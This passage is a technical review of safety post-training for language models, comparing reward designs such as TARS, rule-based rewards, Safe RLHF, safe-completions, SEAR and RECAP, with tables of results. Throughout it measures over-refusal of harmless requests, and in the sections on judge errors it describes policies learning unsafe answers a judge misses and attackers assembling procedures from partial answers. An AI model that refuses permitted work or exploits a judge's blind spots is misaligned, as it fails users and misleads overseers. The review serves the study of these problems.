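The TARS setting has the highest best-of-eight score, but these figures are weak evidence about diversity. The gap between the best-of-eight and average scores is widest for the heavily trained model, whose answers were worse overall but varied at least as much in score. The lowest learning rate also led to a worse trade-off after reinforcement learning than the highest one, even though its best-of-eight score was higher. The experiment shows that the amount of SFT matters, but it does not clearly show why.

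Experiments in mathematics support the explanation more directly. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter model scored about 5% lower after SFT on varied examples than after SFT on repeated ones. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied examples scored about 6% higher. *PriFT* (2026) reports a similar reversal for DFT, a variant of SFT that reweights the training text during training. DFT produced a stronger model than ordinary SFT, but that model then gained less from reinforcement learning, especially with 16 attempts at each problem.

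Developers therefore can't choose a starting model by its post-SFT score alone. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) recommends keeping examples that solve problems by different routes. *SED-SFT* (2026) instead changes the training objective so that the model preserves several continuations only where more than one makes sense.

SFT can also widen exploration. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites studies in which training on a stronger model's solutions let a weaker model find more correct ones. TARS relies on this, since its base model did not write reasoning traces before it was trained on DeepSeek R1's. The risk is repeating a limited set of examples until the model produces little else.

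### Choosing harmless prompts

In the TARS experiments, removing the ambiguous prompts increased refusals without clearly improving safety. The difference was visible at λ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where harmful prompts made up at least half of the training set.

A few well-chosen prompts can work better than a large general collection. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the features of harmful prompts that trigger refusals and builds harmless prompts around them. In fine-tuning experiments, 248 of these prompts reduced over-refusal more than about 22,000 general instructions did. The general instructions rarely contained the features the model had learned to associate with refusal.

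*Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless prompts about the same event or institution. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks the model to argue for a position or persuade someone. Because both prompts share a topic, the model has to consider what the person is asking it to do. Adding these pairs sharply reduced false refusals on new prompts, and the model still refused most requests it was meant to refuse.

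The same principle applies to training a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) paired helpful answers to safe prompts with deliberately generated refusals and marked the refusals as worse.

### Tests on larger models

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran the clearest test of adding harmless prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, on Llama models with three and eight billion parameters. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests and kept the requests that produced both safe and harmful responses, which left 2,388 for the larger model. They then trained that model on its own safe responses to either the hardest half of these requests or a random half.

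In the mixed runs, Gupta and colleagues alternated the same harmful prompts, in the same order, with an equal number of harmless lookalikes. This design isolates the effect of adding harmless prompts. In TARS, the total number of prompts is fixed, so raising λ both adds harmful prompts and removes harmless ones. The results below are for the larger model.

| Training prompts | Successful attacks | Lookalikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
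|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts only | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Random harmful prompts and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on ordinary prompts alone raised refusals only modestly, so the harmful prompts caused most of the over-refusal. Adding lookalikes reversed much of that over-refusal but made successful attacks more common. In the mixed runs, choosing the hardest harmful prompts instead of random ones made the model safer, but it also refused many more lookalikes. No run improved both safety and compliance. The smaller model followed the same pattern but refused even more often.

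Wang and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the STAR-1 safety data with and without its harmless examples. For the 14B model, including the harmless examples lowered average over-refusal from 18.8% to 15.0% and average safety from 92.6% to 88.5%. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data used to fine-tune three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and greater safety usually came with more over-refusal. Adding more safety data sometimes made attacks more successful, possibly because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk.

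Reinforcement learning can improve safety and reduce over-refusal at the same time. Wang and colleagues trained another set of models to look up safety rules when needed, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on harmful and OR-Bench prompts. During reinforcement learning, the 14B model's average safety rose from 97.6% to 98.6%, while over-refusal fell from 17.0% to 5.8%.

Most of that fall came from OR-Bench's hard subset, which closely resembles the harmless prompts used in training. On the other four tests, the average refusal rate fell from 9.1% to 5.5%, compared with 3.5% for the original model, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of prompt, but less strongly. The improvement can't be credited to the mix of prompts alone, because the rewards and the training algorithm changed too.

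A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing what other tasks the model trains on. Reflection AI's safety tasks for Beam had five harmful prompts for every harmless one. But these tasks made up only 5% of the reinforcement learning data for the model that specialized in safety and general behaviour, so harmful prompts were about 4% of that data.

Even so, reinforcement learning raised this specialist's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection AI then trained the final model to match both this specialist and another trained for reasoning and agentic tasks, which partly reversed the two changes. In an earlier comparison with the same data and recipe, increasing the specialist's size from 100 to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% and slightly reduced safety. The best mix may therefore depend on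 model size, but Reflection AI doesn't report comparing different ratios on the large model.

### Limits of the TARS evidence

Kim and colleagues tested λ, light SFT and ambiguous prompts on only one 1.5B model. A larger model may distinguish ambiguous requests more easily and need fewer examples of them. Kim and Kumar later used a 7B version of TARS as a comparison, but this doesn't show how the best mix changes with size. They found that TARS still refused more harmless prompts than their own 1.5B model.

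The safety reward comes from an automatic moderation score, which can miss harmful advice phrased in neutral language. HarmBench uses a different classifier, so the test at least doesn't make exactly the same errors as the training score.

TARS also needs a label for every prompt before training, because the label determines which reward applies. If 1.8% of OR-Bench prompts are harmful, which is Cui and colleagues' upper estimate, training on the 500 ambiguous prompts at λ = 0.5 would reward the model for helping with about nine harmful requests. Other requests, such as the question about staging a massacre for a television show, have no single correct label.

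All the tests use single requests, but earlier messages in a conversation can reveal what a person intends. A question about which medicines are dangerous together means something different after the person mentions a sick parent than after they make a threat. Beam's safety training includes multi-turn conversations, and its judge reads the earlier messages before scoring the reply.

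## Rewards that combine safety with usefulness

TARS can discourage refusal only on prompts that its developers have labelled harmless. On a harmful prompt, a flat refusal gets the same reward as one that explains the danger and suggests something better. To distinguish the two, developers have to score usefulness as well as safety and turn both scores into one reward. They have done this in four main ways: choosing a different score for each kind of prompt, adding the scores, maximizing helpfulness under a limit on harm, and multiplying the scores.

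### Four replies to one question

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal a common model of car. The question could come from a worried owner or from a thief. The table lists four possible replies, their invented safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 1, and their rewards under three formulas.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Safety alone | Equal sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with unsafe detail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
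| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| General safe answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.72 |

A reward for safety alone gives the two refusals the same score, slightly above that of the general answer. A policy trained on this reward learns to avoid the unsafe answer, then gradually stops giving the general one too.

The sum and the product both rank the general answer highest, then the refusal with alternatives, the flat refusal and the unsafe answer. In a GRPO group with one reply of each kind, they also produce nearly the same advantages. The general answer gets +1.31 with the sum and +1.33 with the product, while the unsafe answer gets −1.14 with the sum and −1.13 with the product.

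The sum and the product differ more while the policy is still mostly unsafe. If every reply in a group has a safety score of 0, the sum gives the highest reward to the most helpful one, which is probably also the most dangerous. The product gives them all 0, so the reward doesn't change the policy. The sum also depends on the weights. If helpfulness counts double, the unsafe answer scores 2.0 and the flat refusal 1.2, so training reinforces the unsafe answer over the refusal. With the product, doubling helpfulness only doubles every reward, and GRPO's normalization cancels that out.

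But the product can still reward unsafe answers. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 earns 0.6, more than the refusal with alternatives. Whether training discourages such answers depends on how heavily the judge penalizes a moderate violation.

### A different reward for each kind of prompt

In TARS, Kim and colleagues use one of two scores, depending on the prompt's label:

r = f · r_s for harmful prompts, and r = f · r_h for harmless prompts

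Here r_s is the safety reward from the moderation program. The helpfulness reward, r_h, comes from GRM, an open preference reward model. The software converts GRM's output to a number between 0 and 1. The factor f is 1 if the markers around the reasoning trace are in order and 0 if they aren't, so a badly formatted response gets a reward of 0.

A wrong label can reverse the ranking of the replies. If the developer labels the car question harmful, the four replies earn their safety scores, and the unsafe answer comes last. If the developer labels it harmless, they earn their helpfulness scores, and the same answer comes first. GRM measures general preference, so it may give some harmful answers lower scores, which may soften the reversal. Labelling an innocent question harmful causes the opposite problem, because a flat refusal then earns the full score. Neither label fits the car question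 well, because both owners and thieves ask it.

Kim and colleagues also tried using GRM on the harmful prompts, so that a single preference reward would cover both safety and helpfulness. This gave much the same trade-off between safety and compliance as split rewards. A third version, which used GRM with half the prompts harmless, gave an equivalent trade-off. Split rewards covered a wider range of that trade-off, so a developer could choose a safer but less helpful model. Kim and colleagues also say that splitting the rewards gives a better trade-off, but this comparison supports only the wider range.

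Some recent work still chooses rewards by prompt type and deliberately ignores helpfulness on harmful prompts. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), which trains models that read both images and text, gives every safe reply to a harmful request 0.6, whether it is a refusal or a safety warning, and every unsafe reply −1. The stated reason is to limit over-optimization against the judge, since a policy can't inflate a helpfulness score if there isn't one. Because all safe replies score the same, this part of the reward can't teach a model to suggest alternatives. On harmless requests, the judge rates helpfulness, along with harmlessness and whether the model answered directly, added a warning or refused.

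### Adding up rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are an early example of a sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score for following safety rules:

R = R_help + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Each φᵢ is usually the probability a grader model assigns to a simple statement about the reply, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticizes the user." The weights wᵢ determine how much each statement counts. This resembles rubric scoring, except that one set of rules covers a whole category of requests.

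The best kind of reply depends on the request's category. Some requests call for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests about self-harm call for a soft refusal that acknowledges the person's emotional state. Others call for full compliance, including some that only mention harmful material, such as a request to classify a hateful text. The method therefore still relies on sorting prompts correctly. It also treats the flat refusal in the example as close to ideal for some requests.

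Mu and colleagues had a model write four replies of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then fitted the weights so that, where possible, the better reply in every pair scored at least one point higher than the worse one. For example, if the helpfulness model gives the unsafe answer 1 and the flat refusal 0.1, the rules have to add at least 1.9 more to the refusal than to the unsafe answer. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

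In a blind evaluation, members of the research team compared three large models.

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and safety rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules achieved more than half of the safety gain that human comparisons produced, with very little extra refusal. However, the evaluation included only 70 prompts that called for a hard refusal, and the evaluators knew the policy that the rules encode.

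The results also depended on the grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests but were about as safe. So a poor safety grader can cause over-refusal even when the formula rewards helpfulness.

### A sum for models that look up rules

Adaptive Safe Context Learning, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses a similar sum for a model that can consult a document of 107 safety rules. Their reward is

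R = P_h · P_f · (R_s + R_c − P_r)

R_s is for safety and R_c is for complying with harmless requests. P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup, such as one with a missing argument. P_h removes the whole reward if the model invents rules and pretends to have looked them up, and P_f penalizes formatting errors. Without any such faults, the rewards are:

| Prompt | Unsafe answer | Safe refusal | Safe answer that complies |
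|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmless but sensitive | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Prompts labelled harmful and harmless have the same maximum reward, but the reward for a given answer still depends on the label. On a prompt labelled harmless, an unsafe answer that complies earns twice as much as a refusal. This does little damage if the label is right, because a harmless question seldom leads to a harmful answer. If the label is wrong, training rewards the harmful answer more than the refusal. On prompts labelled harmful, all safe replies earn the same reward, as they do when the reward measures only safety.

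Wang and colleagues also show that a small term in a summed reward can dominate. Their 4B model had begun to look up rules more often than it needed to, so they tried subtracting 0.1 from the reward for lookups on harmless prompts. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped looking up rules on those prompts. GRPO's normalization probably explains much of this, because it magnifies small but consistent differences in reward.

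They instead adjusted each reply's advantage according to how common its behaviour is in the group. If six of eight replies look up rules and two don't, their method multiplies the advantages of the six by about 0.85 and those of the two by about 1.46, so the common behaviour gains less from its frequency alone. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the 4B model's average score on general reasoning from 76.5% to 79.1%. Safety barely changed, but over-refusal rose from 4.4% to 6.0%.

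Besides the reward, the method relied on rule lookups and a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning without either, safety was more than ten percentage points lower at all three model sizes.

A reward that adds up several scores can put safety first if safety's weight is large enough. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a judge scores safety and helpfulness, and the reward combines these scores with a penalty for refusing harmless requests and a small bonus for asking fewer clarifying questions. The researchers kept the bonus small because a larger one, borrowed from earlier work, had discouraged questions when a request was risky. For safety to always outweigh the rest, its weight has to exceed roughly the sum of the other three weights. For the car question, asking whether the person owns the car may be better than any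 of the four replies in the example, although a thief could lie about it.

### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated safety as a constraint. They asked crowdworkers to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

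From these rankings, the researchers trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. A positive cost means that a reply is unsafe, and a negative one that it is safe. The aim is to

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where E is the average over prompts and replies, and d adjusts the strictness of the limit. The algorithm turns this into a single objective, E[R] − λE[C], and changes the multiplier λ as it trains. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the policy is safe enough.

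The car example shows the effect of changing λ. If a reply's cost is one minus its safety score, its combined score is h − λ(1 − s). At λ = 0, the unsafe answer scores highest. Between about 0.22 and 3, the general answer does, and above 3, the refusal with alternatives does. At any moment, the method is therefore a weighted sum, and λ = 1 ranks the replies in the same order as the equal sum. Unlike in a sum with a fixed weight, the developer sets an acceptable level of harm and the algorithm finds the weight.

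Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the weights in between did worse than the adaptive method. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies from a 7B model fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. But the later rounds added prompts that had succeeded as attacks, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint.

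A limit on the average cost can also hide serious failures. If nine replies cost −1 each and the tenth costs +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be safe, but switched to a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily enforce the stricter requirement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stronger conditions. One requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the limit, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

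### From judging the request to judging the output

OpenAI's safe-completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, use the product of safety and usefulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the problem that led to the change. OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. o3 gave detailed specifications when asked a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Its decision depended on how the request was worded, although the risk came from the details in the answer.

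Safe-completions build on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), this method teaches models the text of safety specifications and trains them to reason about that text before answering.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt and ask a reasoning model to consult it. They record the model's reasoning and answer, discard unsafe examples with the help of a judge, and then train on the original prompt without the policy, so the trained model has to recall the rules itself. The second stage is reinforcement learning. BlueDot explains that a judge scores the responses against the specification.

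Safe-completions change both stages. In fine-tuning, the model no longer chooses between complying and refusing. It chooses among three response modes:

- *Direct answer*, for a harmless request.
- *Safe-completion*, which gives general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts a topic but doesn't ban it.
- *Refusal with redirection*, which briefly explains why the model can't help and offers constructive alternatives.

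In reinforcement learning, two reward models read the prompt and the final response. One returns a safety score, s, which is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or clear violation, and something in between for a borderline case. The other returns a helpfulness score, h. The reward is r = h · s.

A response can score high on helpfulness directly, by doing what the person asked, or indirectly, by supporting their wellbeing and underlying goals in another way. For example, it might clearly explain a refusal and offer relevant safe alternatives. A model that can't safely answer can therefore still get a good reward, but an unexplained refusal gets little. If helpfulness meant only doing what the person asked, every refusal of a harmful request would score near zero, and training would do little to encourage thoughtful refusals.

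OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy banned answers to requests that sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. The new one bans "meaningful facilitation", help that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, a model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give a targeted procedure. Without this change, a general answer about car theft could have counted as a violation, and the product of the rewards would have pushed the model back towards refusal.

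The shift away from judging requests is incomplete. If someone openly states a harmful aim, under the policy the model must refuse even information it could otherwise give. Each prompt also needs a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that determines which policy the judge applies. But developers no longer have to decide in advance whether each prompt is harmful, so a mistake about a person's intent doesn't switch the training reward from safety to helpfulness.

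### Evidence for safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini and differed only in safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe-completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, released models that also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

The researchers tested them on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use and sampled four responses to each. More than half of the prompts concerned wrongdoing. A reasoning model sorted them into harmless, malicious and dual-use, meaning the intent was unclear.

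In the controlled pair, safe-completions made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious prompts. Among safe responses, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. A flat refusal gets 1, general safety guidance gets 2 and concrete alternatives get 3, so part of the gain on malicious prompts arises because the scale gives higher scores to the same behaviour that the training rewards.

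The human ratings are better evidence because the reviewers used their own judgment and never saw OpenAI's policy. The ratings cover 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing, and three to five people compared each pair of responses.

| Model | Safe responses | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

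The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

Unsafe responses also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a high or moderate risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only unsafe responses, so they don't measure how often failures happened. In the controlled pair, severity shifted in the same direction. The two models were about equally safe on these prompts, and the one trained with safe-completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

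In the controlled pair, safe-completions slightly lowered safety in one area, malicious prompts about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity. A small loss is plausible because a refusal that goes on to offer help can sometimes leak harmful detail, which a flat refusal can't do.

The evidence favours the whole method over refusal training, and the human ratings make it fairly strong. It doesn't show that multiplying the two scores is better than adding them, because the two models in the controlled comparison differed in their fine-tuning examples as well as their reward, and neither used a sum of the same scores.

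### General answers can still be unsafe

The example gave the general answer a safety score of 0.9, but leaving out the procedure doesn't guarantee that an answer is safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with harmless, dual-use and malicious versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses. The paper's main measure also multiplies safety by helpfulness, but scores safety as either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the mean across all models was 0.42.

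They then sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave. High-level responses on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and only 19% for responses that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. An abstract answer can still reveal a weak point or explain why an attack works. For the car question, advice on protecting a car would probably be safer than a general account of how thieves get in.

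These percentages are a reason not to use a judge that treats vagueness as a sign of safety. They don't prove that reframing makes a response safe, though, because models may use high-level answers for the riskiest requests, which would raise the failure rate of those answers.

Models also remained sensitive to small changes in wording. Given five phrasings of the same dual-use request, they responded safely to all five 53% of the time and to only some of them 25% of the time. Uppaal and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 was shown a prompt it had answered unsafely, it tended to label a limited answer or a refusal as the right strategy. Training the policy to recognize risk is therefore not enough if it still includes harmful detail in its answers.

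### Errors in the two scores

A combined reward needs judgments of both safety and usefulness, and either can be wrong. Uppaal and colleagues compared their grader's ratings with human ratings of responses from one model. For dual-use prompts, the grader's harm ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the human raters differed from one another by 0.56 points. Judges are thus least reliable on the requests where safe-completions should help most.

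When the reward is safety multiplied by helpfulness, missed violations are harmful because the most helpful unsafe answers gain the most from them. Suppose the judge gives the unsafe car answer a safety score of 1 instead of 0 in a fraction q of cases, so that the answer's average reward is q. The unsafe answer then beats the flat refusal if q is above 10%, the refusal with alternatives if q is above 50%, and the general answer if q is above 72%. A policy that already gives good safe answers can therefore tolerate many more of the judge's mistakes than one that can only refuse. But training favors whatever earns more reward, and it may lead the policy to a style of unsafe answer that the judge nearly always misses.

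A helpfulness judge that rewards alternatives may come to reward long lists of them, whether or not they are useful. Since a safe response has s = 1, its reward equals the helpfulness score h, so every bias in the judge directly affects training.

In some tasks, a program can replace the safety judge. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trains models on tasks with explicit permissions, so software can check whether the model broke a rule. The reward is the task score minus a penalty for any violation. Under restricted permissions, the resulting model completed tasks safely in 91.7% of attempts, up from 72.9% before training. Training on the task score alone lowered the rate to 25.0%. The penalized model also used additional resources when permitted, so it had not simply learned to avoid them. No comparable check exists for whether an explanation of car theft would help a thief.

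### Partial answers that add up

A response can also be safe by itself but dangerous when combined with others. Someone might ask ten questions and receive ten general answers, each with a safety score of 0.9 and a reward of 0.72. If the answers together form a working procedure, the combined answer should get a safety score of 0. Refusing every question would have revealed nothing. A judge that reads the whole conversation can catch some of these cases, but not if the person starts a new conversation for each question.

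OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to refuse them a broader range of dual-use requests. This brings back some judgment of the person asking, which safe-completions had made less important. It could reduce the risk from accumulated answers, but it would also make the model less useful to anyone OpenAI flags by mistake.

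### What OpenAI kept and changed

Safe-completions remain part of OpenAI's approach. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's summary for general readers, presents them as the next step after rule-based rewards and reports that both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 use them. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how models should behave, refers to categories of instruction that "require refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025).

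By September 2026, OpenAI had extended the idea to agents, which can act as well as write. Its tests for GPT-6 Astra check whether the model's actions are safe, since an agent could do harm and then describe it in acceptable words. The policy also sets stricter limits for users whom OpenAI knows or believes to be under 18, on subjects such as eating disorders, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. The same answer can be safe for an adult but violate the policy for a teenager, so the judge can grade it correctly only if it is given the user's likely age.

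The main measure in those tests is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's policies. This rate measures only safety, so a model that refused every request would score very well. OpenAI therefore tests separately whether the model refuses legitimate requests or adds unnecessary and judgmental warnings.

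## Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately

The safety rewards in TARS and in OpenAI's safe-completions score only the final answer, so they shape the reasoning trace indirectly. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so penalizing a harmful detail in the answer also makes the careful reasoning before it less likely, and rewarding a refusal given without thinking also reinforces the empty trace.

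An outcome reward is one score for a whole rollout, so it can't show whether the score is due to the thinking or the answer. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A process reward gives separate scores to different parts of the rollout.

In mathematics, rewarding only the final answer still encourages a model to check its reasoning, because a model that notices and corrects a wrong step reaches the right answer more often. Safety training lacks this indirect incentive, because a refusal can earn full reward without any reasoning.

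### Exploring the harmful reading

Kim and Kumar found that open models rarely explore a harmful reading of a prompt. They propose Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning (SEAR), in which the model follows the harmful reading in its trace and then returns to a safe answer. The harmful reading is the counterpart to a wrong step in mathematics. For the question about how thieves steal a common model of car, the model might first work out what a thief would need to know, then conclude that it can help a worried owner without giving those details.

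SEAR takes its exploratory starting model and its answer reward from TARS, the recipe by Kim and colleagues. It uses three rewards:

- *Exploration:* on harmful prompts, the trace earns a reward for pursuing the harmful reading, capped at 0.3.
- *Safety:* on harmful prompts, the final answer earns a reward for being safe.
- *Helpfulness:* on harmless prompts, the whole rollout earns the average of two scores, one from a preference reward model and one from a judge that detects refusals.

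Half the training prompts are harmful and half are harmless, and about a tenth of the harmless ones come from OR-Bench. Kim and Kumar describe the training as a game between two players within one model. One player looks for ways to produce an unsafe response, and the other keeps the final answer safe.

### Two advantages for one rollout

On harmful prompts, SEAR computes the mean and standard deviation of the reasoning rewards separately from those of the answer rewards. Each rollout then has two advantages, one for its reasoning tokens and one for its answer tokens.

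Suppose a group has four rollouts. Two explore the harmful reading, and one of those two ends in an unsafe answer. The other two answer safely without exploring it. The table compares SEAR's advantages with the single advantage each rollout would get if the two rewards were added together.

| Rollout | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Advantage from the sum | Reasoning advantage | Answer advantage |
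|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores, safe answer | 0.3 | 1 | +1.09 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Explores, unsafe answer | 0.3 | 0 | −1.63 | +1.00 | −1.73 |
| Doesn't explore, safe answer (two rollouts) | 0 | 1 | +0.27 each | −1.00 each | +0.58 each |

When the reasoning and answer scores are summed, the update strongly discourages the exploration in the second rollout because of the answer that followed it, and mildly reinforces the traces that did not explore. With separate advantages, the update reinforces both explorations and discourages only the unsafe answer.

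The sum causes a different problem once all four answers are safe. The totals are then 1.3, 1.3, 1.0 and 1.0, and the advantages are +1 for the rollouts that explore and −1 for the others. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the low cap, and exploration alone determines the update.

### Why the summed reward failed

Kim and Kumar first tried adding the two rewards together. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful because only the exploration reward still had room to improve. This also made the model less helpful on harmless prompts, which they attribute to the KL penalty because it limits the policy's drift on harmful and harmless prompts together.

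They then filtered out rollouts whose answers already had the maximum safety score, to keep exploration from dominating late in training. The reasoning became less harmful, which was the opposite of the intended effect. In the starting model, harmful reasoning and unsafe answers usually occur together. The filtered updates mainly discouraged unsafe answers, and because each rollout had a single score, they also discouraged the reasoning before those answers.

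Separate rewards made training stable. The harmfulness of the reasoning rose, as intended, but then levelled off, and the answers stayed safe. Kim and Kumar kept a form of the filter, updating only on rollouts with a non-zero answer advantage. SEAR therefore skips any group whose answers are all equally safe, so exploration can't dominate training as it did when the rewards were summed.

A drawback of separate scoring is that, on harmful prompts, the reasoning tokens get no credit for leading to a safe answer. Their reward encourages exploration whether or not it helps the model decide what to say. Training favours reasoning that leads to a better answer only on harmless prompts, where one reward covers the whole rollout.

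### SEAR's results

Kim and Kumar measured safety on HarmBench prompts under two kinds of attack, and compliance on harmless prompts from XSTest, FORTRESS and FalseReject. They combined the two rates with a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 |
| Summed reward, 1.5B | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 |
| Answer-only reward, 1.5B | 0.892 |

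The answer-only model is a reproduction of TARS, trained on the same data and from the same starting model as SEAR. About half of SEAR's gain over this model comes from adding the exploration reward, and the other half comes from scoring the reasoning and the answer separately.

A quadratic mean is a lenient way to combine the rates, since a model that refused everything would score 0.71, compared with 0 under a harmonic mean. But SEAR's score of 0.930 is possible only if both rates are at least about 85%, so SEAR must have been both fairly safe and fairly compliant.

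Training with competing rewards tends to oscillate, so Kim and Kumar trained four runs and averaged their weights to make the final model. They did the same for the summed and answer-only versions, which makes the comparison fair. But each score comes from one averaged model, so it doesn't show how much single runs vary or whether a gap of 0.02 would appear reliably.

SEAR also kept a higher average score than the other two versions on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and reading, and it was more robust when the researchers started its trace with harmful reasoning. Fine-tuning a model to imitate written traces that explore harm and then turn back gave a worse trade-off between safety and compliance.

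### Learning to recover from flawed reasoning

A model can also practise recovering from harmful reasoning without being rewarded for writing it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested whether the start of a reasoning trace affects the answer. They replaced the first 200 words of one model's reasoning with another's and let the first model continue. Openings from the least safe of five related models lowered the safety scores of the other four by a relative 36% on average. Openings from the safest model raised the smallest model's score from 14% to 51%, but raised a 14B model's only from 68% to 69%.

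Kim and Kumar's measurement of open models lacked this kind of intervention. In these models at least, the reasoning influences the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made.

Peng and colleagues' training method, RECAP, inserts a flawed opening into the reasoning traces for half of the safety prompts. The opening is unsafe reasoning for harmful prompts and reasoning from a model that refuses too much for harmless ones. The policy continues from this opening, and the reward depends only on its final answer. The update skips the inserted words, so it never reinforces them.

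They trained models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for an 8B model, averaged over three runs. The middle column shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same prompts and no planted reasoning.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness on XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
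| Helpfulness on harmless FORTRESS prompts | 90.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| MATH-500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

RECAP avoided the over-refusal that ordinary training caused, and the resulting models were also safer. Ordinary training hadn't increased refusals in a 14B model, so RECAP had less over-refusal to correct there.

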